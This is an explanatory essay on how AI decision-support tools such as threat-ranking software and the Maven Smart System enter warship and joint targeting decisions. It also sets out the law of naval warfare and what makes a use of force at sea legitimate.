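# Human responsibility and the legitimate use of force in AI-assisted naval decisions

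## How a warship decides to use force, and what AI contributes

Navies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find ships and aircraft in sensor data, estimate what they are, rank the threats and propose targets. Much of this software is decision support, meaning that it analyses data or recommends an action and a person decides. That person, usually the ship's commanding officer or an officer acting in the captain's name, is still accountable for any force the ship uses. How reasonable it is to hold that person accountable depends on what they knew, how much time they had and what else they could have done, all of which depend on how the warship decides to use force.

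Computers have had a part in such decisions for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when designers built them from intricate decision trees. Traditional systems usually give the same output for the same input, as does a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). AI decision-support systems instead rely on statistical patterns extracted from large amounts of data. They can handle inputs for which nobody wrote a rule, such as a blurred image of a hull, but users often cannot follow how the system got from input to output.

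### One contact, from detection to assessment

A warship's crew works out what is around the ship and controls its weapons from a compartment called the combat information centre (CIC). Any object the sensors detect is called a "contact", even if nobody has identified it yet. A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, follows an imaginary contact from detection to destruction. In its scenario, a guided missile cruiser is on station about 300 nautical miles off "Nation Q", which has threatened its neighbours. It is two in the morning, and the tactical action officer (TAO) is responsible for the ship's weapons in the captain's absence.

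A passive receiver raises the first alarm when it picks up radar emissions from the direction of Nation Q, but it can't measure the distance to their source. The ship's long-range search radar then finds a faint return, and combining the two gives the contact's position (detection). As the contact closes, another radar measures its altitude, and plotting its movement gives its course and speed (tracking). Software matches the emissions to a type of Nation Q attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship cruise missiles. This establishes what the contact is (classification) and, in this scenario, whose it is (identification).

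When the aircraft is near its maximum missile range, its radar stops searching and starts to track a single target. The TAO takes this as a sign of imminent launch (judgement of intent), finds that the orders in force permit self-defence, and selects a surface-to-air missile (decision). The fire-control computer predicts where the missile will intercept the aircraft, and the TAO authorises "batteries release" (engagement). The ship's sensors track the aircraft until it hits the sea, and its emissions stop (assessment).

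The exercise is a simple case because all the sensors agree and no airliner crosses the same bearing. Even so, nobody aboard has seen the aircraft. The TAO decides to fire based on a library match, a track and a change in how the aircraft's radar is operating. Only the change in the radar is a direct sign of intent, and a pilot who locked on merely to intimidate would produce the same signal.

Several people handle information from the sensors before that order is given. *Division Officer Training*, an older US Navy information sheet, sets out their duties. Radar operators detect and report contacts. An electronic warfare supervisor correlates intercepted signals and reports any threatening emitter to the TAO at once. An identification operator works under a tracking supervisor, who is responsible for the accuracy of the contact data, and a weapons coordinator relays firing orders to the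 gun and missile teams. The TAO makes the main evaluation. The commanding officer designates each TAO in writing and usually delegates the authority to release weapons. Some of the equipment in the sheet has aged, but enlisted specialists still run the radars, identification equipment and displays, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026). The officer who decides has always relied on other people to read the instruments, and AI adds a source of information that the officer cannot question the way they would question a petty officer.

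### Rules of engagement and higher command

Rules of engagement are orders from a state to its forces on when, against whom and how they may use force. They commonly distinguish a hostile act, such as a missile launch, from hostile intent, meaning signs that an attack is about to come. The cruiser's TAO relied on hostile intent. Such rules can be narrower than the law. A government may reserve certain targets for a senior commander or require a warning first, so a captain can have a lawful target in range and no permission to attack it. (The legal tests are a separate matter, and permission under the rules does not replace them.)

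Higher headquarters also influences the judgement before any contact appears. In the training scenario, the battle group commander had already set the warning status to yellow, meaning hostilities were probable, and the anti-air warfare commander raised it to red on the TAO's report. An officer told to expect an attack will read an ambiguous radar return differently than an officer on a routine passage would. A threat-ranking program will also assess that return differently if someone has adjusted its settings for a high state of alert.

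### What is particular to the sea

Warships share the water with tankers, ferries, fishing boats and yachts, and the air above with civil airliners. Two kinds of signal help identify what is nearby. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder, compulsory on most large commercial ships, that broadcasts a vessel's name, position, course and speed. The crew can switch it off or enter false details, and interference with satellite navigation can corrupt the position. Many small boats do not carry AIS, and warships often do not transmit. With identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or aircraft sends a coded query, and a friendly transponder returns the right code. A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but the lack of one proves much less, since the contact may be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with a broken transponder.

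Range makes this worse, because sensors can detect a contact long before anyone can see it, and the crew often has to classify it from its track and emissions alone. Low-flying missiles pose the opposite problem, because the curve of the earth hides them until they are close. A standard approximation puts the radar horizon in kilometres at 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 kilometres, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in roughly a minute and a half.

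Everything from detection to the decision has to fit into that interval. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) includes the time needed to detect and identify the threat, pass information around the force, and decide. The best argument for automation at sea is that software saves seconds on identification that a person could use for judgement, though a commander could also use them to fire sooner.

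Communications fail too, and the cause may be unclear. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), three US Navy officers, describe a strike group that may have only minutes to respond after an adversary locates one of its destroyers. The staff must work out whether a lost satellite link means broken equipment, accidental interference or jamming. They must also decide whether to switch on radars that would show them more of their surroundings but reveal their position. A ship that has lost communications may be unable to reach the headquarters that holds the authority it needs, or the databases ashore that its software depends on.

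The people on a warship who decide whether to use force are aboard the ship that may be attacked. A captain who waits for better evidence may lose the ship and everyone in it, whereas a planner ashore may lose only an opportunity. This danger gives the crew a strong claim to defend themselves early, and also a reason to believe a machine that reports a threat.

### Where AI enters aboard ship

Attempts to help the crew with this load go back to the 1990s. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes Horizon, a 1990s demonstration program for a ship's sonar supervisor. It fused separate pieces of information into a measure of confidence in a contact's classification. The Canadian defence research establishment DREV (1998) studied a real-time system for the Canadian Patrol Frigate that would fuse all available data into one tactical picture and help operators counter threats. The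 aims have hardly changed since then, but machine learning has widened the range of data a system can use.

Trained models detect and classify objects in camera, radar and satellite data. *The Future Of Maritime Interactions In The Age of AI* describes SatShipAI, a commercial system that finds vessels in images from the European Sentinel-1 satellite and flags suspicious ones by their movements and their closeness to other ships. Smugglers depart from normal patterns of movement, but a trawler following fish or a freighter with engine trouble may do so too. A flag therefore gives a reason to look more closely at a vessel but does not establish hostile intent.

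Data fusion joins the separate reports into one track. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation as combining satellite, radar, acoustic and AIS data, and the company says it can alert operators when conditions they have set are met. Fusion can expose false information, for instance when a ship's broadcast position disagrees with its radar position. But it can also hide false information if the display shows a single symbol with no sign of uncertainty, because the officer may not learn that the ship's identity comes from a name somebody typed into a transponder.

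Threat ranking comes next. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) presents air defence as a chain of target classification, intent recognition, threat assessment and weapon allocation. The method in its title asks experts to compare criteria in pairs and turns their answers into weights. In a simple version, a contact's threat score is the weighted sum

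S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the contact's rating on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Take invented numbers, with weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for nearness and 0.2 for threatening emissions. A fast, distant and almost silent aircraft rated 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.59. A slow boat nearby with its fire-control radar on, rated 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, scores 0.51 and comes second. Swap the weights for speed and emissions, and the boat leads by 0.75 to 0.35. The sensors have reported nothing new. Somebody's earlier opinion about what matters has changed the order in which the TAO looks at the contacts.

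The last step before a decision is to match weapons to targets. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ship manuals, calls this "threat-to-weapon pairing" and treats it as a standard function of a combat system. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel at which Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales distinguished software that improves the picture from software that suggests actions. People may still catch errors in the picture, but far less human checking remains when a machine selects the action.

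### Planned strikes and the Maven Smart System

A navy also fires missiles at targets that pose no immediate threat to any ship. This process is slower and involves a much larger staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lays out a six-phase joint targeting cycle for US forces, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still includes it. The phases may overlap. Lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and planners keep a no-strike list alongside the target list.

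The joint targeting cycle covers deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets, and dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear or become available during the current operation, usually within a day. The steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This is the part of the joint process most like a ship's own sequence. One of the doctrine's examples is a vessel carrying weapons of mass destruction that has just appeared, heading towards the force. The same general intelligence standards apply, but the doctrine allows staff to attack such a target knowing it in less detail.

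The best-documented AI system in this process is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It descends from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort of 2017 to sort drone footage by computer vision. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reduces its functions to three: it generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that it fuses radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a common picture, finds the friendly unit best placed to strike and drafts courses of action. Set against the six phases, the reported uses look like this:

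| Phase | What commanders and staff do | Reported use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Set aims, priorities and limits | Little direct use so far |
| 2. Target development | Study, check and rank possible targets | Maven cross-references databases and produces ranked lists |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Compare weapons and their likely effects | Maven matches munitions to targets |
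| 4. Decision and force assignment | Approve targets and assign units | Maven proposes units and courses of action |
| 5. Planning and execution | Plan the mission in detail and strike | AI tools help to locate and track targets |
| 6. Combat assessment | Judge the results | Maven reviews damage reports and produces new lists |

Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven from late 2024. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helped coordinate other modules and did not itself recommend targets. Maven's fusion and damage assessment tools are older than any large language model, which supports Defense One's account. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI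 and other suppliers.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

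These figures count targets struck, not targets that Maven proposed, and don't include an error rate. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence records didn't reflect the change. Defense One infers that targeting moved faster than staff could check it. Officials blamed human error, and Klare considers the role of AI unclear. On either account, nobody corrected the false entry at any later step, which is the risk of a fast process that relies on old records.

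### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

According to Defense One, US policy still requires a human to select every target, which keeps Maven a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes the two by how their errors cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vessel for a warship will attack it unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

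Military writers describe the human role as in, on or out of the "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person has chosen the target. With a human on the loop, the system can act on its own while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts on preset parameters and sensor data without human input. Decision support belongs in the first group, at least in principle.

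The formal separation between the software's advice and the human's decision is thin where the software connects to weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that a commander using Maven can identify a target and choose a strike package by clicking on a screen, as Klare reports. Ships have had something similar for years. The Tacticos combat management system, which Thales makes and more than 200 ships use, displays contacts and lets the same operators engage them with the ship's weapons. A person still has to click, but they may have checked the information for ten minutes or not at all. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned at the 2023 panel against reducing the person to a "rubber stamp". Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, makes that more likely.

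There are two ways to redraw the line, by a system's capacity or by its use. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher on the same panel, took the first approach. She counted any system able to connect its data processing to the use of force as a decision-making system, whether or not a human is in the loop. Blanchard and Bruun take the second, citing the US Patriot air defence missile, which leaves the engagement to its operator in manual mode but engages the selected target itself in "auto-fire" mode. Their approach suits warships better, because the capacity test would put many ordinary combat systems in the same class as a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own.

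A ship can therefore change category in the middle of a watch. The US Navy specification provides for "doctrine", here meaning instructions the crew enters beforehand to select and adjust the combat system's automated reactions to threats. One setting requires the TAO to approve each engagement, while under another the system may respond before the TAO has spoken. In the second case, the human decision that matters is the one made when somebody entered the doctrine, perhaps hours earlier and with no contact on the screen.

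## When an attack at sea is lawful

An attack needs a legal basis whether the tactical action officer approves it on the spot or the combat system carries it out under settings that someone entered hours before. Commanders face the legal questions in roughly this order: which body of law applies, what kind of vessel the contact is, whether they may attack it or only capture it, and what the attack would do to civilians. Software can supply facts and probabilities for all of these questions, but they come much closer to providing an answer for an enemy frigate than for a tanker.

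### Armed conflict, self-defence or law enforcement

The cruiser in the training scenario fired in self-defence. In peacetime, Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force against an armed attack, which many states take to include an imminent one. The force must be necessary and proportionate. The TAO therefore needed evidence that the aircraft was about to fire. If Nation Q had already been at war with the cruiser's country, the TAO could have attacked the same aircraft because it belonged to the enemy's armed forces, whatever its pilot intended.

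Against smugglers, pirates and illegal fishing boats, a warship acts much as a police force would. It may use force only as a last resort, and no more than the situation requires. (Whether the US strikes on suspected drug boats come under these rules or under the rules of war is the main legal dispute about them.)

Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues*, which applies the law to the 2026 war with Iran, explains that an international armed conflict exists whenever two states are engaged in hostilities, even if they deny it. Oman's sultan says the country is neutral, but Iran has reportedly struck Omani territory, which may have made Oman a party to the war. Oman's status matters because navies may not attack in neutral waters, and the Strait of Hormuz runs through the territorial seas of Oman and Iran. Unless it is jammed, a navigation system can locate a ship in the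 strait to within metres, but no sensor can determine whether the water there is neutral, because that depends on Oman's legal status.

Captains seldom decide alone which law applies. Their government decides which law it considers applicable and tells them through the rules of engagement. The software must be set up for the same law, because an estimate of hostile intent is central evidence in a self-defence case but nearly irrelevant against an enemy warship in wartime. If a crew uses wartime settings on a peacetime patrol, the display may mark contacts as targets that the crew has no right to attack.

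### What kind of vessel it is

*The humanity compass* (Smit and Thynne, 2025) divides the law of naval warfare into three branches. International humanitarian law governs the fighting and the protection of its victims, the law of neutrality governs relations with states outside the war, and prize law governs the capture of ships and cargo. Under each branch, what a navy may do to a vessel depends heavily on the vessel's status.

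A warship belongs to a state's armed forces, carries their markings, and has a commissioned officer in command of a crew under military discipline. An enemy warship is always a military objective. According to Just Security, a navy that has positively identified an enemy warship may attack it without warning unless the ship has clearly surrendered or is in neutral waters. The same rules apply to naval auxiliaries such as supply ships and troop transports, which usually have civilian masters, but merchant ships have far more protection.

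| Contact | May a navy attack it? | May a navy capture it? | What AI can supply | What a person has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy warship | Yes, without warning | Yes | Class of ship, from its hull, radar or sound | Whether it has surrendered or is in neutral waters |
| Enemy naval auxiliary | Yes, without warning | Yes | Type of ship, ownership, past meetings with warships | Whether it is serving the armed forces at present |
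| Enemy merchant ship | Only if it becomes a military objective | Yes | Flag, owner, route, likely cargo | Whether it contributes effectively to military action |
| Neutral merchant ship | Only if its conduct costs it its protection | Only for a reason, such as contraband or breach of blockade | Flag, likely destination, gaps in its AIS track | Whether there are grounds for a search, and what its conduct amounts to |
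| Hospital ship, small coastal fishing boat or rescue craft | No, while innocently employed | No, while innocently employed | Markings, size, normal pattern of movement | Whether it has taken part in hostilities |

The sinking of the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena is a case of the simplest kind. In early March 2026, a US submarine torpedoed the ship off the southern coast of Sri Lanka (Burgess, 2026, *Hegseth: Iranian Warship Sunk by U.S. Submarine Torpedo*). No US submarine had sunk an enemy warship with a torpedo since the Second World War. Sri Lanka's navy rescued 32 of the roughly 180 crew. Early reports said at least 80 people had died, and the Iranian state broadcaster later reported 104 deaths (Press TV, 2026, *Iran vows to avenge 104 sailors martyred in US torpedoing*).

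Press TV's *'We are not armed'* (2026) reports an Iranian judicial official's later claim that a recording of the frigate's last communications shows it was unarmed and on a training mission. Even if this is true, the Dena was still a warship, and stating that a ship carries no weapons is different from surrendering. Just Security's experts consider the US and Israeli attacks on Iran's naval vessels lawful because of the vessels' status, and add that the attacks apparently took place outside neutral waters. Two other Iranian naval vessels, the Bushehr and the Lavan, were interned in Sri Lanka and India, where the United States may not attack them.

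A recognition model is most useful in a case like the Dena's. If it correctly matches a hull or a propeller noise to an Iranian frigate, it has supplied almost everything the law requires. The commander still has to check the ship's position and look for signs of surrender. After the attack, the Second Geneva Convention requires all possible measures to search for survivors, though a submarine has little room for them and reveals its position by surfacing.

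It is much harder to judge from a merchant ship's hull whether the ship is a lawful target. In 1982 Argentina sank the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British military had taken over to carry equipment to the Falklands. An image classifier could have correctly labelled it a container ship, but it was a lawful target because it was carrying equipment for the military.

An enemy flag is enough to make a merchant ship an enemy vessel, but a neutral flag doesn't prove that a ship is neutral, because enemy ownership or control can override it. Smit and Thynne note that nearly three-quarters of the world's merchant fleet sails under the flag of a country other than its owner's. One of the largest container ships afloat is Swiss-owned and Liberian-flagged, with an Indian master and a multinational crew. Software can check company registers and past voyages for signs of enemy control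 much faster than a watch officer could, and what it finds may justify searching the ship.

### Capture before attack

Instead of attacking a merchant ship, a navy can stop and search it, divert it, or capture it and bring it before a prize court, which decides whether the captor may keep the ship or its cargo. If the captor can't bring the ship into port, it may in some circumstances sink it, but only after taking the crew, passengers and ship's papers to safety. The United States allows this even for neutral ships, while the United Kingdom does not.

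A navy may capture an enemy merchant ship because of the ship's nationality alone. It needs another reason to capture a neutral ship, and the classic one is that the ship is carrying contraband, meaning goods that are useful in war and bound for territory the enemy controls. Oil being shipped to Iran could qualify, but oil that Iran is exporting could not. The navy may attack a ship carrying contraband only if the ship resists being searched.

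A commander who is unsure what a ship is carrying can lawfully use the right to search it. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a freighter is carrying missile parts, because the ship switched off its AIS near a military port. That is a good reason to board the freighter, but not to sink it. No treaty sets a percentage at which suspicion is enough for an attack, and a boarding team can open the containers to see what is inside.

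Before attacking a merchant ship, a navy must establish that the ship is a military objective. The ship must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A ship that lays mines, carries troops or passes tactical intelligence to the enemy will normally meet this test. Software might detect that a trawler transmits every time a destroyer passes. The skipper could be reporting to the enemy's navy or telling other boats to move their nets, and only a report to the navy could make the trawler a target.

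The biggest disagreement is over whether tankers carrying a belligerent's oil exports may be attacked. On the traditional view, which Just Security's experts share, income from trade is too remote from the fighting to count as a contribution to military action. They point out that the law already allows states to act against enemy trade through contraband rules, blockades and capture. Those measures would lose much of their purpose if the income from a ship's cargo were enough to justify sinking it.

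The United States takes a broader view and also counts objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight as military objectives. In *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* (2025), James Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, defends this test for the sea. He argues that only naval law permits economic warfare, and that both sides in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s attacked shipping that sustained the other's ability to fight, as Russia and Ukraine have done in the Black Sea. This practice is weak evidence of what the law allows, since belligerents also do things that it forbids. Iran could also use the broader test to argue that the oil exports of any Gulf state fighting it are military objectives. Most of its attacks on merchant ships in 2026 have been on tankers.

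In September 2026, US drones fired missiles into the engine rooms of two Iranian government tankers anchored off Iran's coast, north of the US blockade line, according to Axios' *U.S. strikes Iran tankers under new "tanker for tanker" policy*. Officials described the strikes as retaliation for Iranian attacks on shipping and as a deterrent. Earlier US strikes on tankers were used to stop them from violating the blockade, but these two ships had not crossed the line.

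The test for a military objective does not include retaliation or deterrence. Government ownership alone does not make a ship a lawful target, because a state can own an ordinary commercial tanker. If the two ships had been refuelling Iran's navy, they were probably auxiliaries and lawful targets. If they only carried oil for export, the strikes were lawful, if at all, only under the broad American view. The officials' reasons, as Axios reports them, don't show which was the case.

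AI could help a lot with that inquiry. A model could search months of satellite images for meetings between a tanker and a frigate, or estimate whether the tanker is loaded from how low it sits in the water. A person would still have to decide whether three meetings last spring mean that the tanker is serving the navy now. On the war-sustaining view, software could do much of the work, since it can estimate the value of every cargo and rank the ships by it. The choice of legal test would then determine which ships appear on the list, much as the weights in a threat-ranking program determine which contact comes first.

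A merchant ship escorted by enemy warships is open to attack even if it is neutral, so Iran could lawfully attack a neutral tanker in an American convoy. Neutral merchant ships escorted only by neutral warships keep their protection. On the day of the tanker strikes, US forces were guiding about 40 ships through the strait, a US official told Axios. Whether such guidance amounts to an escort is a legal judgement. Tracking software can show which ships are moving together, but ships in a narrow channel always move together, whether or not they are under escort.

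### Ships that break a blockade

US Central Command (CENTCOM) has also used Hellfire missiles to enforce its blockade of Iranian ports, disabling two vessels that had, by its account, failed to comply with warnings, as Fabey (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026*. A blockade closes an enemy's ports to ships of all nations. It is lawful only if the blockading state declares it, enforces it effectively and applies it equally to ships of every flag. According to Global IHL Initiative's *Naval warfare* (2026), a blockade is unlawful if it aims to starve civilians or can be expected to harm them excessively. Egypt, Indonesia and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) chaired the consultations with states that produced this document, which offers guidance and creates no new obligations.

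Breaking a blockade makes a ship liable to capture, but it does not by itself make the ship a military objective. A 1936 agreement on submarine warfare, which predates the concept of a military objective and still binds 51 states, forbids a warship to sink or disable a merchant ship before taking its passengers and crew to safety. The exceptions are when the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. The ICRC legal adviser Abby Zeith explains in *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) that force was to increase in stages, such as a blank charge followed by a shot across the bow. The Global IHL Initiative likewise limits force to the minimum needed to make the ship comply or submit to capture.

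Lawyers disagree about whether a disabling shot is legally an "attack". If it is, the commander must first verify that the ship is a military objective, which is hard when nobody has searched it. New Zealand's military manual treats clear resistance as enough to establish this, since stopping the ship keeps the blockade effective, but it does not count merely changing course to escape as clear resistance. The alternative is to treat the shot as enforcement of prize law. The commander then does not have to prove any contribution to military action but must go through the stages. This explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the warnings and keeps capture as the aim.

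On either reading, CENTCOM's strikes could have been lawful. A Hellfire is small for an anti-ship weapon, and the missiles disabled the two vessels without sinking them. It still matters how many warnings the crews received, how long they had to respond and whether a boarding team could have stopped them. A decision-support system could record every radio call, translate the replies and predict when a ship will cross the line. A ship that holds its course for 20 minutes without answering may be defying the blockade, or its radio may be broken. A finding of "persistent refusal" depends on what the crew understood and chose to do, which cannot be established from a track on a display.

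### Civilians aboard and nearby

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. A commander must also take precautions in attack to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Proportionality forbids an attack that can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

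These rules work differently at sea because the ship is the target. A soldier on land may have to decide whether a person is a fighter, while a submarine captain has to decide whether a vessel is a warship, and an attack on it endangers the whole crew, whatever their jobs. Kraska argues that the law is looser at sea in three ways. First, more things count as military objectives because the law at sea includes war-sustaining trade. Second, commanders need to take only "reasonable" precautions, rather than all "feasible" ones as on land. Third, the proportionality assessment counts civilians near the target but not those aboard it.

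Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains the modern rules on targeting, but under Article 49(3) those rules apply to warfare at sea only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. The major naval powers insisted on the words "on land" because they did not want the treaty to change the law on blockades and merchant shipping. Article 57(4) separately requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air.

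Lawyers have argued about the result ever since. In the 1980s Elmar Rauch argued that a blockade also "affects" civilians on land, and that blockades had harmed civilians far more than naval bombardment had in the two world wars. Henri Meyrowitz replied that a single sentence could not overturn a body of law that the drafters had meant to preserve. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an influential but non-binding restatement of the law written by experts, applies the Protocol's narrower definition of a military objective and its "feasible" standard to war at sea, which Kraska considers a mistake.

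Kraska is right that the treaty does not require the manual's approach. But a gap in a treaty doesn't establish what customary law permits, and customary law binds every state, including the United States, which never joined the Protocol. Zeith writes that the ICRC rejects more lenient rules at sea, and that several states took the same position in the consultations. The difference between "reasonable" and "feasible" precautions may also be small in practice. Kraska reports that the United States has described feasible precautions as reasonable ones, consistent with the mission and the risk to its own forces.

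The legal disagreement also rests on a factual one. Kraska thinks lower standards make sense because attacks at sea are less likely to hit civilians. Zeith describes crowded waters, with about 112,500 merchant ships in the world fleet and some two million seafarers, and considers the risk of mistaking civilian vessels for military ones high. Both descriptions can be accurate, Kraska's for the middle of the Pacific and Zeith's for the Strait of Hormuz, so a commander in the strait cannot assume that few civilians are nearby.

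The question of which people aboard a target count toward proportionality has the largest consequences. In January 1945 a Soviet submarine sank the Wilhelm Gustloff, an armed German transport carrying nearly 10,000 people, including thousands of children. Most of those aboard died. Kraska considers the ship a lawful target because it carried guns and about 1,000 naval personnel, and notes that nobody tried the submarine's captain. The absence of a trial proves little, since the captain belonged to the winning side. Kraska reaches the same conclusion about the Lusitania, a British liner carrying munitions that a German submarine sank in 1915. The San Remo experts disagreed, judging the loss of 1,198 lives disproportionate.

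Kraska's position on warships is close to that of several navies. The US Navy's handbook does not generally require a commander to assess the people aboard a lawful target one by one, "absent particular information". Kraska's position is much weaker for merchant ships. The Global IHL Initiative counts crews and passengers in the proportionality assessment even when a merchant ship has become a military objective. A commander who leaves a ferry's passengers out of the assessment is relying on a disputed reading of the law.

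AI matters here because it can provide that information. If a thermal camera and a counting model show 300 people on the deck of a supposed troopship, the commander can no longer treat the passengers as unknown. Software can also predict whether a passing ferry will be near the target when a missile arrives. An anti-ship missile flying at 270 metres per second needs a little over six minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and in that time a ferry doing 20 knots moves almost four kilometres. Once a ship has such a tool, using it becomes a reasonable precaution, and a commander who fails to do so is harder to excuse.

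Kraska's examples of reasonable precautions include radio warnings, boarding before using force, and postponing an attack if small civilian craft enter the area. Software could prompt a watch officer to consider any of them. Calculation can partly determine whether there is time for a warning, but not whether to accept the added danger to one's own ship.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective. This is plausible for some inputs, such as the number of people on a deck or the reach of a blast. It is much less plausible for the judgment of whether civilian harm would be "excessive". For example, if an attack on a minelayer would probably kill the eight crew members of a passing fishing boat, a model can refine the figure of eight and estimate how many mines the ship would have laid. The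 two quantities have no common unit, so if the software combines them in a single score, somebody has already decided how many fishermen's deaths would be acceptable to prevent a minefield.

### Targets on land

When a ship fires at a target ashore, the rules for attacks on land apply, as Just Security notes. Commanders must take all feasible precautions, and civilians inside a targeted building undisputedly count. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a specialist in the law of naval warfare, writes in "AI and Naval Operations" (International Law Studies, *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law*, 2026) that the legality of an AI system has to be considered separately for attacks on land targets and for attacks on targets at sea or in the air above it, because the two bodies of law differ so much.

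Heintschel von Heinegg also calls for training both models and operators, and for involving operators in every stage of a system's development. The legal division makes both more urgent. Testing a model on warships in open water shows little about how well it can distinguish a barracks from a school. An operator used to identifying only types of ship may not think to check who is inside a building.

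The US missile strike on the girls' school in Minab shows that verifying a target on land involves checking whether a building's use has changed. Intelligence records had not been updated to reflect the building's change of use. US forces were using Maven heavily that day, but this does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target.

The law is the same whether the outdated entry reached the planners through a person or a program. A building's former use does not make it a military objective, because the test concerns the circumstances at the time of the attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify what the building is now. An honest mistake does not automatically violate this duty, and criminal liability for one is a separate question. Whether the planners met this duty depends on the age of the entry, when somebody last checked it, and whether available recent images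 would have shown a school.

Image recognition can help with this check. A program could compare each stored description with the latest images and flag any building whose surroundings have changed, such as a former barracks with a new wall and a playground. It could also do harm by copying the old label into a ranked list, where it would look like a fresh assessment. The planner of a strike on a fixed site usually has time to have someone look at a new photograph and find out whether the program checked the label or only copied it, whereas the cruiser's TAO had only minutes before the aircraft could launch its missile.

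## What makes the use of force legitimate

A use of force is legitimate when it is justified in four respects: there is a legal basis for using force at all, the person who orders it has the authority to do so, the reasons for it fit the individual target, and courts, legislators and the public can examine an account of it. People can therefore have good grounds to object to an attack even if the commander identified the target correctly and followed the law of naval warfare. For example, the commander may have had no authority to fire, or the government may refuse to explain why it ordered the attack.

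Accuracy concerns only whether a claim is true, such as the claim that a boat is carrying cocaine. Even certainty about the cargo doesn't establish that anyone may sink the boat. Legality covers more, including the legal basis for using force and much of what makes a reason for it good enough, but a state can often obey the law without telling its citizens what it did or why.

The public can be wrong about whether a use of force is legitimate. It may, for example, approve of an attack because someone lied about it. Many people still use "legitimacy" to mean how an action looks to others, and Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, defines legitimacy in war as the perception that the purpose is right, the conduct just and the outcome beneficial. But she also calls some legitimacy "illusory", which makes sense only if there is a standard that public opinion can get wrong. Perception still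 matters to a navy, which needs foreign ports, allies and recruits.

A ship's captain needs a legal basis to use force legitimately, because the captain's power to use force comes from the law. Some people think a good enough cause can replace a legal basis. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without authorisation from the UN Security Council, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate, partly because it had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. Even if that reasoning holds for governments facing a massacre, it does not apply to a captain.

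### How each part can fail on its own

In 1929 a US Coast Guard cutter sank the I'm Alone, a Canadian schooner, in the Gulf of Mexico, and one of the crew drowned. The schooner was smuggling liquor, and the Coast Guard was responsible for stopping such ships. Two commissioners, one from each country, accepted that the cutter could use reasonable force to board and seize the schooner, but found that nothing in international law justified sinking it on purpose. The United States had identified the ship correctly and explained what it had done, but it had no legal basis for the force it used.

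A captain lacks the authority to attack a lawful target if the rules of engagement reserve that decision for a senior commander. Suppose only the fleet commander may approve attacks near a neutral coast, because an incident there could draw the neutral state into the war. A captain who sinks an enemy frigate just outside neutral waters without asking has made a decision that belonged to the fleet commander, even if the captain identified the ship correctly and reports everything.

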